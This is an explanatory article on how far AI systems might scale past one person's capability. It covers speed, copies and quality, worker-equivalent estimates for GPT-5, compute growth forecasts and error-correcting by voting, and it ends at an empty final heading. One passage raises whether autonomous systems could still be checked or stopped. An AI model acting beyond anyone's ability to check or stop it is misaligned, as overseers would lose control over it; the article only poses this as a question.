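# How far artificial systems could scale beyond one person's capability, and what limits them

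## What it means to be a hundred or a million times one person

An artificial intelligence (AI) system scales beyond one person's capability when it does more mental work than a single human could. Operators might run the system faster, run many copies of it, organise the copies into teams, or build a system that thinks better. Writers speak of a hundred, ten thousand or a million times one person, but these multipliers mean little unless the writer states what is being multiplied. A system may think a hundred times as fast as a person, do the work of a hundred people, or produce a hundred times as much value, and none of these implies the others.

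*Compute* is computing capacity, which researchers measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or as a number of reference chips, often Nvidia's H100. Developers spend compute on *training*, which builds a model from data, and on *inference*, which runs the finished model. Language models read and write in *tokens*, each a word or a piece of a word, so a count of tokens roughly measures how much a model has done. An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, without a person directing each one. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) contrasts agents, which can work on their own for minutes or hours, with chatbots, whose exchanges are often short and self-contained.

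### Speed, headcount, quality and output

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms that a mind far more capable than ours could take: speed, collective and quality superintelligence.

Speed is the easiest to define. The EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* uses Bostrom's definition, under which such a system has the abilities of an ordinary human mind and differs only in working far more quickly. His example is a software emulation of a human brain on fast hardware. In a passage reproduced in Milan (2024), *On the potential of superfast minds*, an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The last figure is about right, since eight hours times a million is about 913 years of thought without sleep. Here "a hundred times"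 means finishing the same mental task in a hundredth of the time. The speedup applies only to thinking. Bostrom writes that to a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, a dropped teacup seems to take hours to reach the carpet. A chemical reaction or a colleague's reply would seem similarly slow.

The EA Forum's entry on collective superintelligence defines it as many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. The natural unit is the worker equivalent, the amount of running AI that does as much as one full-time person on tasks the AI can do. Estimates for the same system vary widely with the method. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* calculated worker equivalents for GPT-5 in 2025 from an estimated 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at about 380 words a minute for eight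 hours gets through some 240,000 tokens, which would make GPT-5 equivalent to 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million. An older method, dividing the available computing power by an estimate of the brain's, gives about 100,000. Epoch AI combined the two token methods into a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

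Improvements in the quality of intelligence are hard to express as a multiple of one person. The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. It could carry out tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people do things that no other animal can. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, compares baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better ones, and says it is not obvious how to multiply qualitative intelligence by any particular factor.

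These forms can't always substitute for one another. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* argues that a corporation can design every part of a smartphone, because that job splits into pieces that one person can handle, but no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute. Ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to discover general relativity. According to the guide to Bostrom's book, a person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times as fast, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit faster than one. The guide also suggests that a fast mind can do whatever a comparable crowd can by doing the parts in turn. A crowd brings varied knowledge and approaches, but a single fast system could also vary its approach over time. The differences between the forms matter a good deal for a task with a deadline,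 but Bostrom expected them to fade in the long run, because a superintelligence of any one form could eventually develop the others.

A fourth quantity, useful output, is the one most people care about. It is the amount of valuable finished work produced in a given time, and machine activity is a poor guide to it. Among OpenAI's research staff, the median user of its agent Codex generated 56 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and in the legal department the rise was 13-fold. Those figures measure how much more text the models wrote, and the number of discoveries or sound contracts could have risen by far less.

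The size of the gap can only be guessed at present. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine an AI company whose researchers have 50 times as much working time as a normal company's, whose workforce is 50 times as large, and whose every employee is world-class. That is 2,500 times the labour, before counting the better staff. Greenblatt's best guess is that, with the same stock of chips, the company would improve its algorithms about 20 times as fast. He bases this on the reverse comparison, in which he thinks a company with a fiftieth of the time, a fifth of the staff and nobody above the median would make at most about a tenth of normal progress. Neither number comes from an experiment, but it is hard to see how 2,500 times the labour could produce anything close to 2,500 times the progress without more chips.

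### Why there is no single scale

Measuring intelligence itself might avoid the need to choose a yardstick. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) counts an agent as more intelligent the better it reaches its goals across many different environments. An environment is anything an agent can observe and act in, even a simple coin-guessing game, and it gives rewards for success that total at most 1. An agent's score is a weighted sum of its expected total rewards in every such environment that a computer program could describe. Each extra bit in the shortest program that describes an environment halves its weight, so simpler environments count for more. In symbols, the score of agent π is Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes environment μ, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment.

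The resulting order is sensible for simple agents. An agent that acts at random ranks near the bottom. One that keeps a table of which actions have worked well does better, and better still if it remembers more and plans a step ahead. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue ranks below the agent with the table because it can only play chess. AIXI, a theoretical agent, achieves the maximum by definition.

However, ranking systems by this score does not show how many times more capable one is than another. Nobody can compute the score, because no general procedure finds the shortest program, and nobody knows what a person would score. The cap on rewards also limits how high a score can go. If a person scored 2% of AIXI's maximum, no system could score a hundred times as much, whatever it discovered. Twice the score also would not mean twice the work, or half the time, on any actual job.

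Even the ranking of agents depends on a convention, because a program's length depends on the reference machine, roughly the programming language, it is written for. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple reference machines would matter little for highly intelligent agents. But Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that, if the machine need not be simple, some choices give AIXI a score close to the minimum, and any strategy a computer could follow scores close to the maximum under some choice. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also objects to the weighting, because almost all environments need a program longer than 100 bits, yet performance on the few that need less determines almost the whole score.

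Large differences in intelligence can be real even if intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, accepts that intelligence is not one quantity, but notes that the gap between chimpanzees and humans is plain even though animal intelligence has no single scale either. An artificial system could likewise be far more capable than a person, even though calling it "a hundred times as intelligent" may mean nothing.

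### AGI and ASI

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, uses the score in this looser way. It takes from the score the idea of a continuum, though how far that continuum extends above the human level is disputed, and defines two regions on it by comparison with people.

One set of definitions treats artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. It must do so across virtually all domains of human activity, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The definition specifies a date because better tools make people more capable, and a group with unlimited technology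 could first build an ASI and then have it solve the problem.

Twenty thousand experts working for ten years put in 200,000 person-years. The ASI would have to surpass their result within about one year, which is equivalent to roughly 200,000 times the labour of one person. The definition doesn't specify how a system must do this, and a single ASI may consist of millions of instances running in parallel. Genewein and colleagues mention an earlier scheme with a lower bar. Its top level requires a system to outperform individual experts and doesn't mention large groups.

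They expect the gap between AGI and ASI to be crossable partly because digital minds have advantages that grow with effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms. They list six:

| Advantage | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Current language models can take in several books in seconds |
| Internal processing speed | More compute speeds up the thinking, through faster sequential steps or more parallel ones |
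| Working memory and memorisation | A system can keep far more in view than a person can, and memorise large parts of the internet |
| Substrate independence | A system can move to a faster or more energy-efficient computer, possibly while it runs |
| Lossless replication | Operators can copy a system together with everything it has learned, and can pause, back up and resume the copies |
| High-bandwidth sharing of experience | Copies can exchange recorded experience or, if they are similar enough, the raw learning signal |

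Most of these raise speed or headcount. Memory and shared experience are the most likely to raise quality, though nothing in the list guarantees it. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces an earlier, longer list of ten by Bostrom. It includes the ease of editing software and the shared goal of a "copy clan", a group of near-identical programs. It also gives a ratio of ten million between the speed of a microprocessor, about 2 billion cycles a second, and the maximum firing rate of a neuron, about 200 times a second. This ratio is easy to misuse, because it compares components and doesn't measure speed of thought. The brain makes up for slow parts by using a great many at once, and GPT-5, on Epoch AI's estimate, needed 100 to 600 billion operations for each token.

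### A person with machines, or machines alone

The meaning of any multiplier also depends on whether it describes a person who commands AI systems or the systems acting without that person.

In some places, people already command machines as part of their ordinary work. By June 2026, the heaviest 1% of daily Codex users inside OpenAI regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day by running several agents in parallel. The person still chooses the tasks and judges the results, and has limited time to do both. If a hundred agents each hand in one piece of work an hour, their supervisor receives 800 pieces over an eight-hour day and has 36 seconds for each.

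Systems that act alone don't have to wait for a supervisor. Genewein and colleagues considered defining ASI as a system that performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of people. They decided against it, in part because the label "human obsolescence" is misleading. Even if people could add no thinking of their own, the system would still need them to direct it towards results that people find worthwhile.

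Several questions depend on whether people direct the systems or the systems act alone. If a person must approve each step, that person's attention is one of the parts of the job that do not speed up, and it also limits how fast AI could improve AI. The political danger in that case is that a few people might command the capacity of a whole nation's workforce. If the systems act alone, the pressing question is whether anyone can still check or stop them. The effect on wages also differs, because a tool that needs a skilled user makes that user more productive, while a system that needs no user competes with that person for the job. Physical limits and the overhead of coordinating many copies apply in both cases.

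### One project at a hundred times

A hypothetical research project would take one biologist 100 weeks, of which 60 are spent on reading, design, analysis and writing, and 40 on waiting for cells to grow.

At 100 times the speed of thought, the 60 weeks of thinking shrink to three working days, but the cells still take 40 weeks. The project therefore takes 40.6 weeks instead of 100, which is about two and a half times as fast. A 100-week project in pure mathematics, with no waiting, would take one week.

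A hundred worker equivalents at ordinary speed would take longer than the fast mind to finish the same project, because they have to divide the work and keep one another informed. A common way to model this loss is to count N workers as N to the power λ, with λ below 1. Greenblatt and Lifland use 0.7 for the growth of a research staff from 800 to 4,000, and 0.3 from there to 200,000. If those values also applied to a much smaller team, a hundred workers would count as 25 or 4, and the project would take 42 or 55 weeks. The mathematical version would take 4 or 25 weeks, compared with one week for the fast mind. The hundred workers could instead each run a separate project, producing a hundred results after the full 100 weeks.

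There is no agreed way to calculate a multiplier for quality. One could divide the system's chance of success by the biologist's, but the result can reach 100 only if the biologist's chance is 1% or less, and it cannot exceed 2 if the biologist's chance is 50%. A better mind might also notice that existing data already answer the question, and skip the 40 weeks. Or it might solve a problem that the biologist would never have solved, in which case there is no human time to divide by.

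A hundred times the useful output means a hundred results of equal value in the 100 weeks that one used to take. That would require a hundred different projects worth doing, since repeating a discovery adds little, and enough laboratory space for all of them. If the biologist is in charge and needs one week to understand and check each result, the checking alone fills the 100 weeks. At two weeks each, output is capped at 50 times, however fast or numerous the machines are. Machines acting alone would not face that cap, but nobody would have checked their results.

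## Running faster and running more copies

The fast mind and the hundred ordinary workers in the biologist's project could run on the same chips. An operator with a fixed stock of chips can run a few copies of a model quickly or many copies slowly, and memory largely determines how much speed the operator must give up to run more copies.

### What sets a model's speed

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the tokens before it. For every new token, the chips must read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory, along with stored results for the text so far (the key-value cache). Reading this data usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so speed depends mainly on *memory bandwidth*, which is how much data the chips can read from memory each second. Processing existing text is much faster because the model can process all its tokens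 at once. A model that reads a 100,000-token book in seconds would need about 17 minutes to write one at 100 tokens a second.

Every conversation with a model uses the same weights, so the chips can read the weights once and produce the next token for hundreds of conversations together, a technique called batching. Chips produce the most tokens overall when they serve many users at once, according to Tom's Hardware, but each user then gets a slower reply.

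*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, gives a hypothetical example in which a model with 10 trillion parameters, or weights, runs on 1,000 chips from 2027. Each chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 720 terabytes a second. At half a byte per parameter, the weights fill 5 terabytes. Dean sets aside 1.8 terabytes for other purposes, leaving 11 terabytes, enough for the caches of 440 conversations of 20,000 tokens each. For each round of tokens, each chip must read the weights and all the caches, 16 terabytes in total, which it can do 45 times a second.

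An operator who wants speed can instead spread the model over ten chips and serve only ten conversations. The caches are tiny, so each round requires reading only 5.3 terabytes, and ten chips read ten times as fast as one. Dean assumes the links between the chips are fast enough not to slow them down.

| | Many slow copies | Few fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Copies on 1,000 chips | 440,000 | 1,000 |
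| Tokens per second, each copy | 45 | 1,350 |
| Tokens per second, all copies | 19.8 million | 1.35 million |
| Data read for each token | 36 gigabytes | 530 gigabytes |

Making each copy 30 times as fast cuts the number of copies by a factor of 440, so total output falls by a factor of about 15. That could be a good choice for a long proof in which every step depends on the last, but it would be a poor one for checking a million separate invoices.

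Dean lists the Cerebras WSE-3, a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer. It keeps its memory next to the processors and reads it about 5,800 times as fast as an H100 reads its own. But each chip holds only 44 gigabytes, so the weights in Dean's example would fill 114 of them. At $2 million to $3 million each, they would cost between $230 million and $340 million.

How these speeds compare with a person's depends on whether speed is measured in tokens or in finished work. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 tokens of human thought in an eight-hour day is about 8 tokens a second, so the slow copies would run at 5 times human speed and the fast ones at about 160 times. But a model may need more tokens than a person does for the same task. At 100 tokens a second, GPT-5 would take between 17 minutes and almost three hours to write, in sequence, the 100,000 to a million tokens it needed for software work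 that takes a person an hour. A model that writes 12 times as fast as a person thinks might therefore finish the task 3.6 times as fast as the person, or take nearly three times as long.

### Neurons and transistors

Far larger multiples come from transistors being ten million times as fast as neurons. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, assumes that doing the work of one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations in sequence. A machine could then still think 10,000 times as fast as a person.

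Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as an illustration of what physics permits, not a prediction of how many operations a full simulation of a neuron would take. The thousand operations cover only the information that a spike passes on. Calculating whether the neuron should fire is a separate step. There is no consensus on how many transistors that would take, but Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand steps in series.

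The illustration also assumes an unusual machine, in which each neuron has its own circuits and the rules for its behaviour are built into the wiring, so nothing has to wait for memory. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the simplest version of such a machine could not learn, because nobody could change its rules. Today's chips reuse the same circuits for billions of weights. This lets one chip run any model that fits, but producing each token involves waiting for the weights to arrive. A processor that runs at 2 billion cycles a second goes through about 44 million cycles per token at 45 tokens a second, and still about 1.5 million at 1,350 tokens a second.

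Transistors are much faster than neurons, which suggests that artificial systems could run well above present speeds, but how fast a system thinks depends on how many steps a thought takes and how long the data for each step take to arrive. On the hardware companies are buying now, 10,000 times human speed does not look realistic, but speeds between a few times and a few hundred times human speed do.

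### How many workers the chips amount to

In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 7 million worker equivalents. It divided the number of tokens GPT-5 generated in a day by the number of tokens in one person's working day.

Epoch AI estimated the first number in two ways, one from hardware and one from usage. OpenAI had an estimated 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, enough for about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably uses 50 to 300 billion of its parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, or 100 to 600 billion operations per token. That gave Epoch AI a range of roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. On the usage side, ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day at perhaps 4,000 tokens each, and software that called the model directly may have added another 25%, for a total of 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two estimates gave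 a median of 19 trillion, which looks plausible beside the 980 trillion tokens that Google's models reportedly processed in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day.

The second number, tokens per working day, is much harder to estimate. It is 240,000 if one of GPT-5's tokens is worth one token of human thought, but between 800,000 and 8 million based on software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The median estimate of 7 million workers implies about 2.7 million tokens per working day. The number also varies by task, and in translation GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person would. This variation is one reason the 90% interval for the number of workers is so wide, from 400,000 to around 300 million.

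The older method, based on the brain's computing power, assumes 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 8.6 × 10¹⁹ a day. At that rate, OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day would match about 116,000 brains. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and describes it as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million. That is an error, because 7 million is 70 times 100,000 and about 60 times 116,000.

Even a ratio of 60 overstates the disagreement, because the brain method counts brains that run day and night, while the token method counts people who work eight hours a day. Each brain would do the work of three such people, so 116,000 brains equal about 350,000 workers, and the two methods differ by a factor of 20.

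The rest of the gap comes from efficiency. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain would perform about 120 trillion operations for each token's worth of thought, 200 to 1,200 times as many as GPT-5 uses per token. The brain method assumes that a machine needs as much computation as a brain to do the same work. On the tasks GPT-5 can do, it appears to need less, even after allowing for the extra tokens, so the token method seems the better guide for those tasks. Neither method applies to tasks that GPT-5 fails at no matter how many copies attempt them.

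Measured purely by headcount, OpenAI's whole fleet was probably already equivalent to a million people by 2025, for tasks the model could do. How much of that a single customer could use depended on their budget. Epoch AI estimated that an hour-long software task cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer. A hundred worker equivalents would therefore have cost $800 to $8,000 for an eight-hour day, and a million of them $8 million to $80 million.

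### How long another hundredfold or millionfold would take

The stock of hardware has grown quickly since that estimate. In November 2026, Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power, which counts only arithmetic, had grown 2.6-fold. The index behind the higher figure, which Li (2026) introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

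Agents benefit from both, because everything an agent has read and written so far becomes input to its next step. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports Nvidia's own measurements, in which the new Vera Rubin system handles up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as its predecessor, the GB300. Total capacity will rise more slowly, since most of the world's chips are older.

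If OpenAI's capacity grew as fast as the world's, its 7 million worker equivalents became about 32 million by the autumn of 2026. The uncertainty range grows in proportion, to between about 2 million and 1.4 billion. This assumes the company still runs a model as cheap to run as GPT-5.

Effective compute grows even faster. Genewein and colleagues multiply three trends from the past decade. Compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Together these give 11.25-fold growth a year, which they round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion, so for every copy that runs today, 10 billion could run then, more than the number of people alive.

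They also estimate that if the growth in spending can't last, better hardware and algorithms alone would still make a given piece of AI work at least four times cheaper every year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A day's work by a million worker equivalents, which cost $8 million to $80 million in 2025, would cost $8 to $80 in 2035.

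The number of years needed to reach a given multiple of today's capacity is the logarithm of that multiple divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. The table shows the results for several growth rates.

| Growth per year | What grows at this rate | Hundredfold | Millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | Effective compute, according to Genewein and colleagues | 2 years | 6 years |
| 4.6× | Hardware capacity to run agents, in the latest year | 3 years | 9 years |
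| 4× | AI work that a fixed budget buys | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 2.5× | Computing power of newly sold chips, since 2024 | 5 years | 15 years |
| 1.5× | Compute per dollar, with no other gains | 11 years | 34 years |

All these rows assume steady growth, which is the weakest part of the calculation. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. Suppose capacity grows 4.6-fold in the first year and the logarithm of the annual growth factor then shrinks by a fifth each year, giving 3.4-fold growth in the second year and 2.7-fold in the third. Capacity would grow a hundredfold in a little over four years, but it would never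 grow a millionfold because it would level off at about 2,000 times what it is today.

Money is one reason to expect a slowdown. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output, and the large cloud companies have been increasing theirs by about 70% a year. If total spending grew at that pace, it would reach about $5 trillion a year in three years and almost $120 trillion a year in nine, more than the whole world now produces in a year.

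The leading AI companies' computing power has also been growing faster than the supply of chips. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled each year through 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of that year. If they kept quadrupling while the world kept tripling, they would use about 80% within five years, and after that they could grow no faster than the industry. Sustaining their pace would then require spending on AI to more than double each year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI starts to dramatically speed up economic growth. Growth showed little sign of slowing by late 2026. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter alone.

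A hundredfold increase within three to five years therefore looks achievable without faster economic growth. A millionfold increase, however, would depend mostly on algorithms unless spending grew explosively. Over ten years, threefold annual gains from algorithms would multiply to about 59,000, while the hardware trend would contribute a factor of 58. Algorithms have improved at roughly that pace for a decade, but most of the evidence concerns training. The record for running models is shorter, and nobody knows how much further the cost of running a model of given ability can fall.

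### The forecasts for 2027

In *AI 2027*, Dean projected in April 2025 that by the end of 2027 the leading AI company would use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent system, each thinking at 500 words a second, or 50 times human speed. A table in the same forecast gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens (about 320 words) a second. Dean assumes a person thinks at ten words a second, so this is about 32 times human speed.

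The 600,000 copies in this forecast would generate 22 trillion tokens a day, slightly more than GPT-5 did in 2025. The forecast is so dramatic because of the quality of these tokens, not their volume, since each would come from a system far better than any human researcher.

So far, the hardware has kept up with the forecast. Dean expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and 40 million a year later. Epoch AI counts about 20 million sold by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were in operation. Another year of 2.6-fold growth would bring the total sold to more than 50 million by the end of 2026.

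The number of copies and their speed depend on chip design and model size as well as the stock of chips. Dean assumes that AI helps the leading company design a specialised chip for inference. In the forecast, the company's best model also shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027, even as it improves from the level of a median researcher to vastly beyond it. Dean says that this part of the forecast depends far more on the scenario's rapid progress than the projections of chip production do.

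Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made similar predictions about what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In October 2024 he wrote that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it by about 2027, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He based the speed on existing systems, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20 seconds. He thought better chips had roughly offset the slowdown from larger models. *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that in a January 2026 essay Amodei compared the country to 50 million Nobel Prize winners.

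Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many AI agents chip production could support. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the scarce component in AI chips, from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many chips manufacturers could build, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. With today's most capable models, agents working around the clock would put in as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. An agent can work 168 hours a week and an employee works about 40, so that is between 33 and 167 million agents.

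By that measure, matching the working hours of 50 million geniuses would take 7% to 36% of all this hardware. No single data centre will have that much, but one company might, since OpenAI used an estimated 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Li and Bye count only hours, so the share would be smaller if each agent did more in an hour than a person does. They note that agents can work much faster than people, but that the quality of their work varies.

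It is harder to judge whether the inhabitants would be geniuses. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-built proof about the equations of fluid flow (the forced Navier–Stokes problem) and a software project in which AI translated 500,000 lines of code into another programming language in under two weeks. Yet Epoch AI reports in *Our latest work* that when it tried six models on its own staff's work in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the two with the highest scores on its index of general capability. The headcount in Amodei's forecast looks attainable on roughly the schedule he gave, but the evidence for the rest of the forecast is mixed.

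Companies might also build more capacity than customers will pay for. If even a fifth of the compute in Li and Bye's projection earned money at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold each year. In mid-2026, however, capacity was short, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

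### Stronger models may cost more to run

Estimates of how many copies could run can mislead if they assume the model stays the same, because a system able to replace a scientist may need far more computation than one that debugs a program. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that growth could be slower than they project if more advanced systems need much more compute and a large share of useful work requires those systems. They think this is especially likely where people compete. For example, cheap AI helps both the attackers and the defenders of a computer network, so each side has a reason to use more AI and to use the best available. Developers may also spend much of the new compute on research and simulations, leaving less for running copies.

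By Li and Bye's figures, the hardware that could run 33 to 167 million agents on the most capable models could run about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. Choosing the stronger models therefore cuts the number of agents by a factor of 11 to 57. Harder work also takes more tokens. Koparkar cites usage data in which agents consume 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request.

If a model good enough for most research used ten times as many parameters per token as GPT-5 and needed ten times as many tokens for a day's work, each worker equivalent would take 100 times as much compute. OpenAI's 7 million worker equivalents of 2025 would then have been 70,000. That is still several times the roughly 10,000 people who work at the leading AI companies, but far fewer than the population of most countries. Each worker equivalent would also be slower, unless the operator ran even fewer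 copies to speed them up.

However, the price of a given level of ability has been falling quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that it falls 5-fold to 13-fold a year, partly because of competition between suppliers, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that AI prices are falling faster than those of any other transformative technology in history. A model that is expensive to run at first may be cheap two years later. A hundredfold increase in the cost of each task would delay reaching a given number of copies by three years if capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, or by two years if effective compute grows tenfold a year.

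A single increase in the cost of running a model would only delay very large numbers of copies, but repeated increases could prevent them, at least for the best model of the day. If the running cost rose enough with each generation to offset improvements in chips and algorithms, the number of copies of the best model would stay roughly constant, and only older models would become plentiful.

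## Getting many copies to work as one

A million copies of a model can do a million times the work of one copy if the work consists of separate pieces, such as invoices to check. On a single problem they will do less. Some copies duplicate others' work, and some have to wait for the result of an earlier step. Copies also spend effort exchanging findings. If every copy communicates with every other, 10 copies form 45 pairs and a million form 500 billion. A hierarchy in which each manager directs ten subordinates needs only about 111,000 managers for a million copies, but a finding then passes through six layers of summary on its way to the top. Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may agree on a wrong answer.

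### The parallel penalty

The usual way to model these losses is to count N workers as N to the power λ. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) traces this to a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones and calls it the stepping-on-toes effect.

Multiplying one copy's output by G takes G^(1/λ) copies. At λ = 0.5, for example, a hundredfold gain takes 10,000 copies, and a million copies produce a thousand times as much as one.

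| λ | What a million copies count as | Copies needed for a hundredfold gain | Copies needed for a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 63 | 4.6 million | 100 billion billion |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 trillion |
| 0.7 | 16,000 | 720 | 370 million |
| 0.9 | 250,000 | 170 | 4.6 million |

A modest change in λ therefore matters more than several years of growth in the supply of chips, but the estimates of λ are poor. The values of 0.7 and 0.3 that Greenblatt and Lifland use for an AI company's staff are judgements, not measurements. The history of human research doesn't pin down λ either, because Jones's model has a second exponent, β, for how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When growth is steady, technology in the model grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the research workforce, so we can estimate only the ratio from the historical record. A λ of 0.5 with a β of 1 fits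 as well as a λ of 1 with a β of 2.

Even a good estimate for human researchers might not carry over to AI. People bring different knowledge to a problem, which reduces duplication, but they need meetings and training. The exponent must also vary with the work, from close to 1 for the invoices to close to 0 for a calculation in which every step needs the previous result.

### Compounding errors and voting

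Even a low error rate can also ruin a long project, whether one copy or many carry it out. Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single failure ruins the result. The chance of completing the task is then p^n. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000. At 99.9%, it has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps, but practically no chance of completing a million.

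Checking each step makes a long task much more likely to succeed. If a test catches 90% of the errors and the agent redoes every step that fails, an error rate of 1% per step falls to about 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps without an error rises from 37% to 90%. When no such test exists, several copies can attempt the same step and vote.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues calculated how much voting is necessary. Their system collects answers to a step until one answer leads every other by k votes. In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, and the winner is correct with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k), where p is the probability that a single answer is correct. If p is 99.9% and k is 3, about one step in a billion goes wrong, so a million-step task succeeds 99.9% of the time.

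The required vote lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If a model gets one step in a thousand wrong, making the task a thousand times longer raises the required lead from three to four. Even a model that gets one step in ten wrong could finish a million steps with 95% probability with a lead of eight, which would take about ten votes per step.

All of this assumes that errors are independent and that the right answer is the most common one. If copies of a model choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time at some step, a vote that ends when one answer leads by three gets that step right only 23% of the time, which is worse than asking one copy. A chain of a million steps will usually fail if it contains one such step.

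### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as more disks were added.

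The team called GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, separately for every move. Each call gave the model the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. The system threw away badly formatted answers and those longer than 750 tokens, because about 10% of answers over roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. It accepted an answer once that answer led by three votes, and it made every move correctly.

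The puzzle was unusually easy to split. The prompt gave the strategy, so no copy had to devise one. The steps were tiny and nearly uniform, and each needed only a short description of the position, whereas a step in writing software may depend on thousands of earlier decisions. Each step also had only one right answer, so the system could count votes by matching identical text. Voting on long stretches of work is far more expensive, because two long answers rarely match. Meyerson and colleagues' formula implies that voting on blocks of 10,000 moves would cost about 15,000 times as much as voting on single moves.

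The errors were also close to independent. When the team ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. Yet in the full run, one step needed 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason. A task with more varied steps would probably contain more steps like that one.

Each move starts from the position the last one produced, so the copies worked one after another, and only the votes on a given move ran in parallel. The extra copies made the work reliable but not faster, at about three times the cost of single answers.

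Someone still has to work out how to divide the problem. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had some agents propose ways to divide a problem and others vote on them. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers, which schoolchildren learn to do in small steps. They leave open whether some important problems can't be divided this way, or whether finding the division would take too much computation.

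### Teams against a single agent

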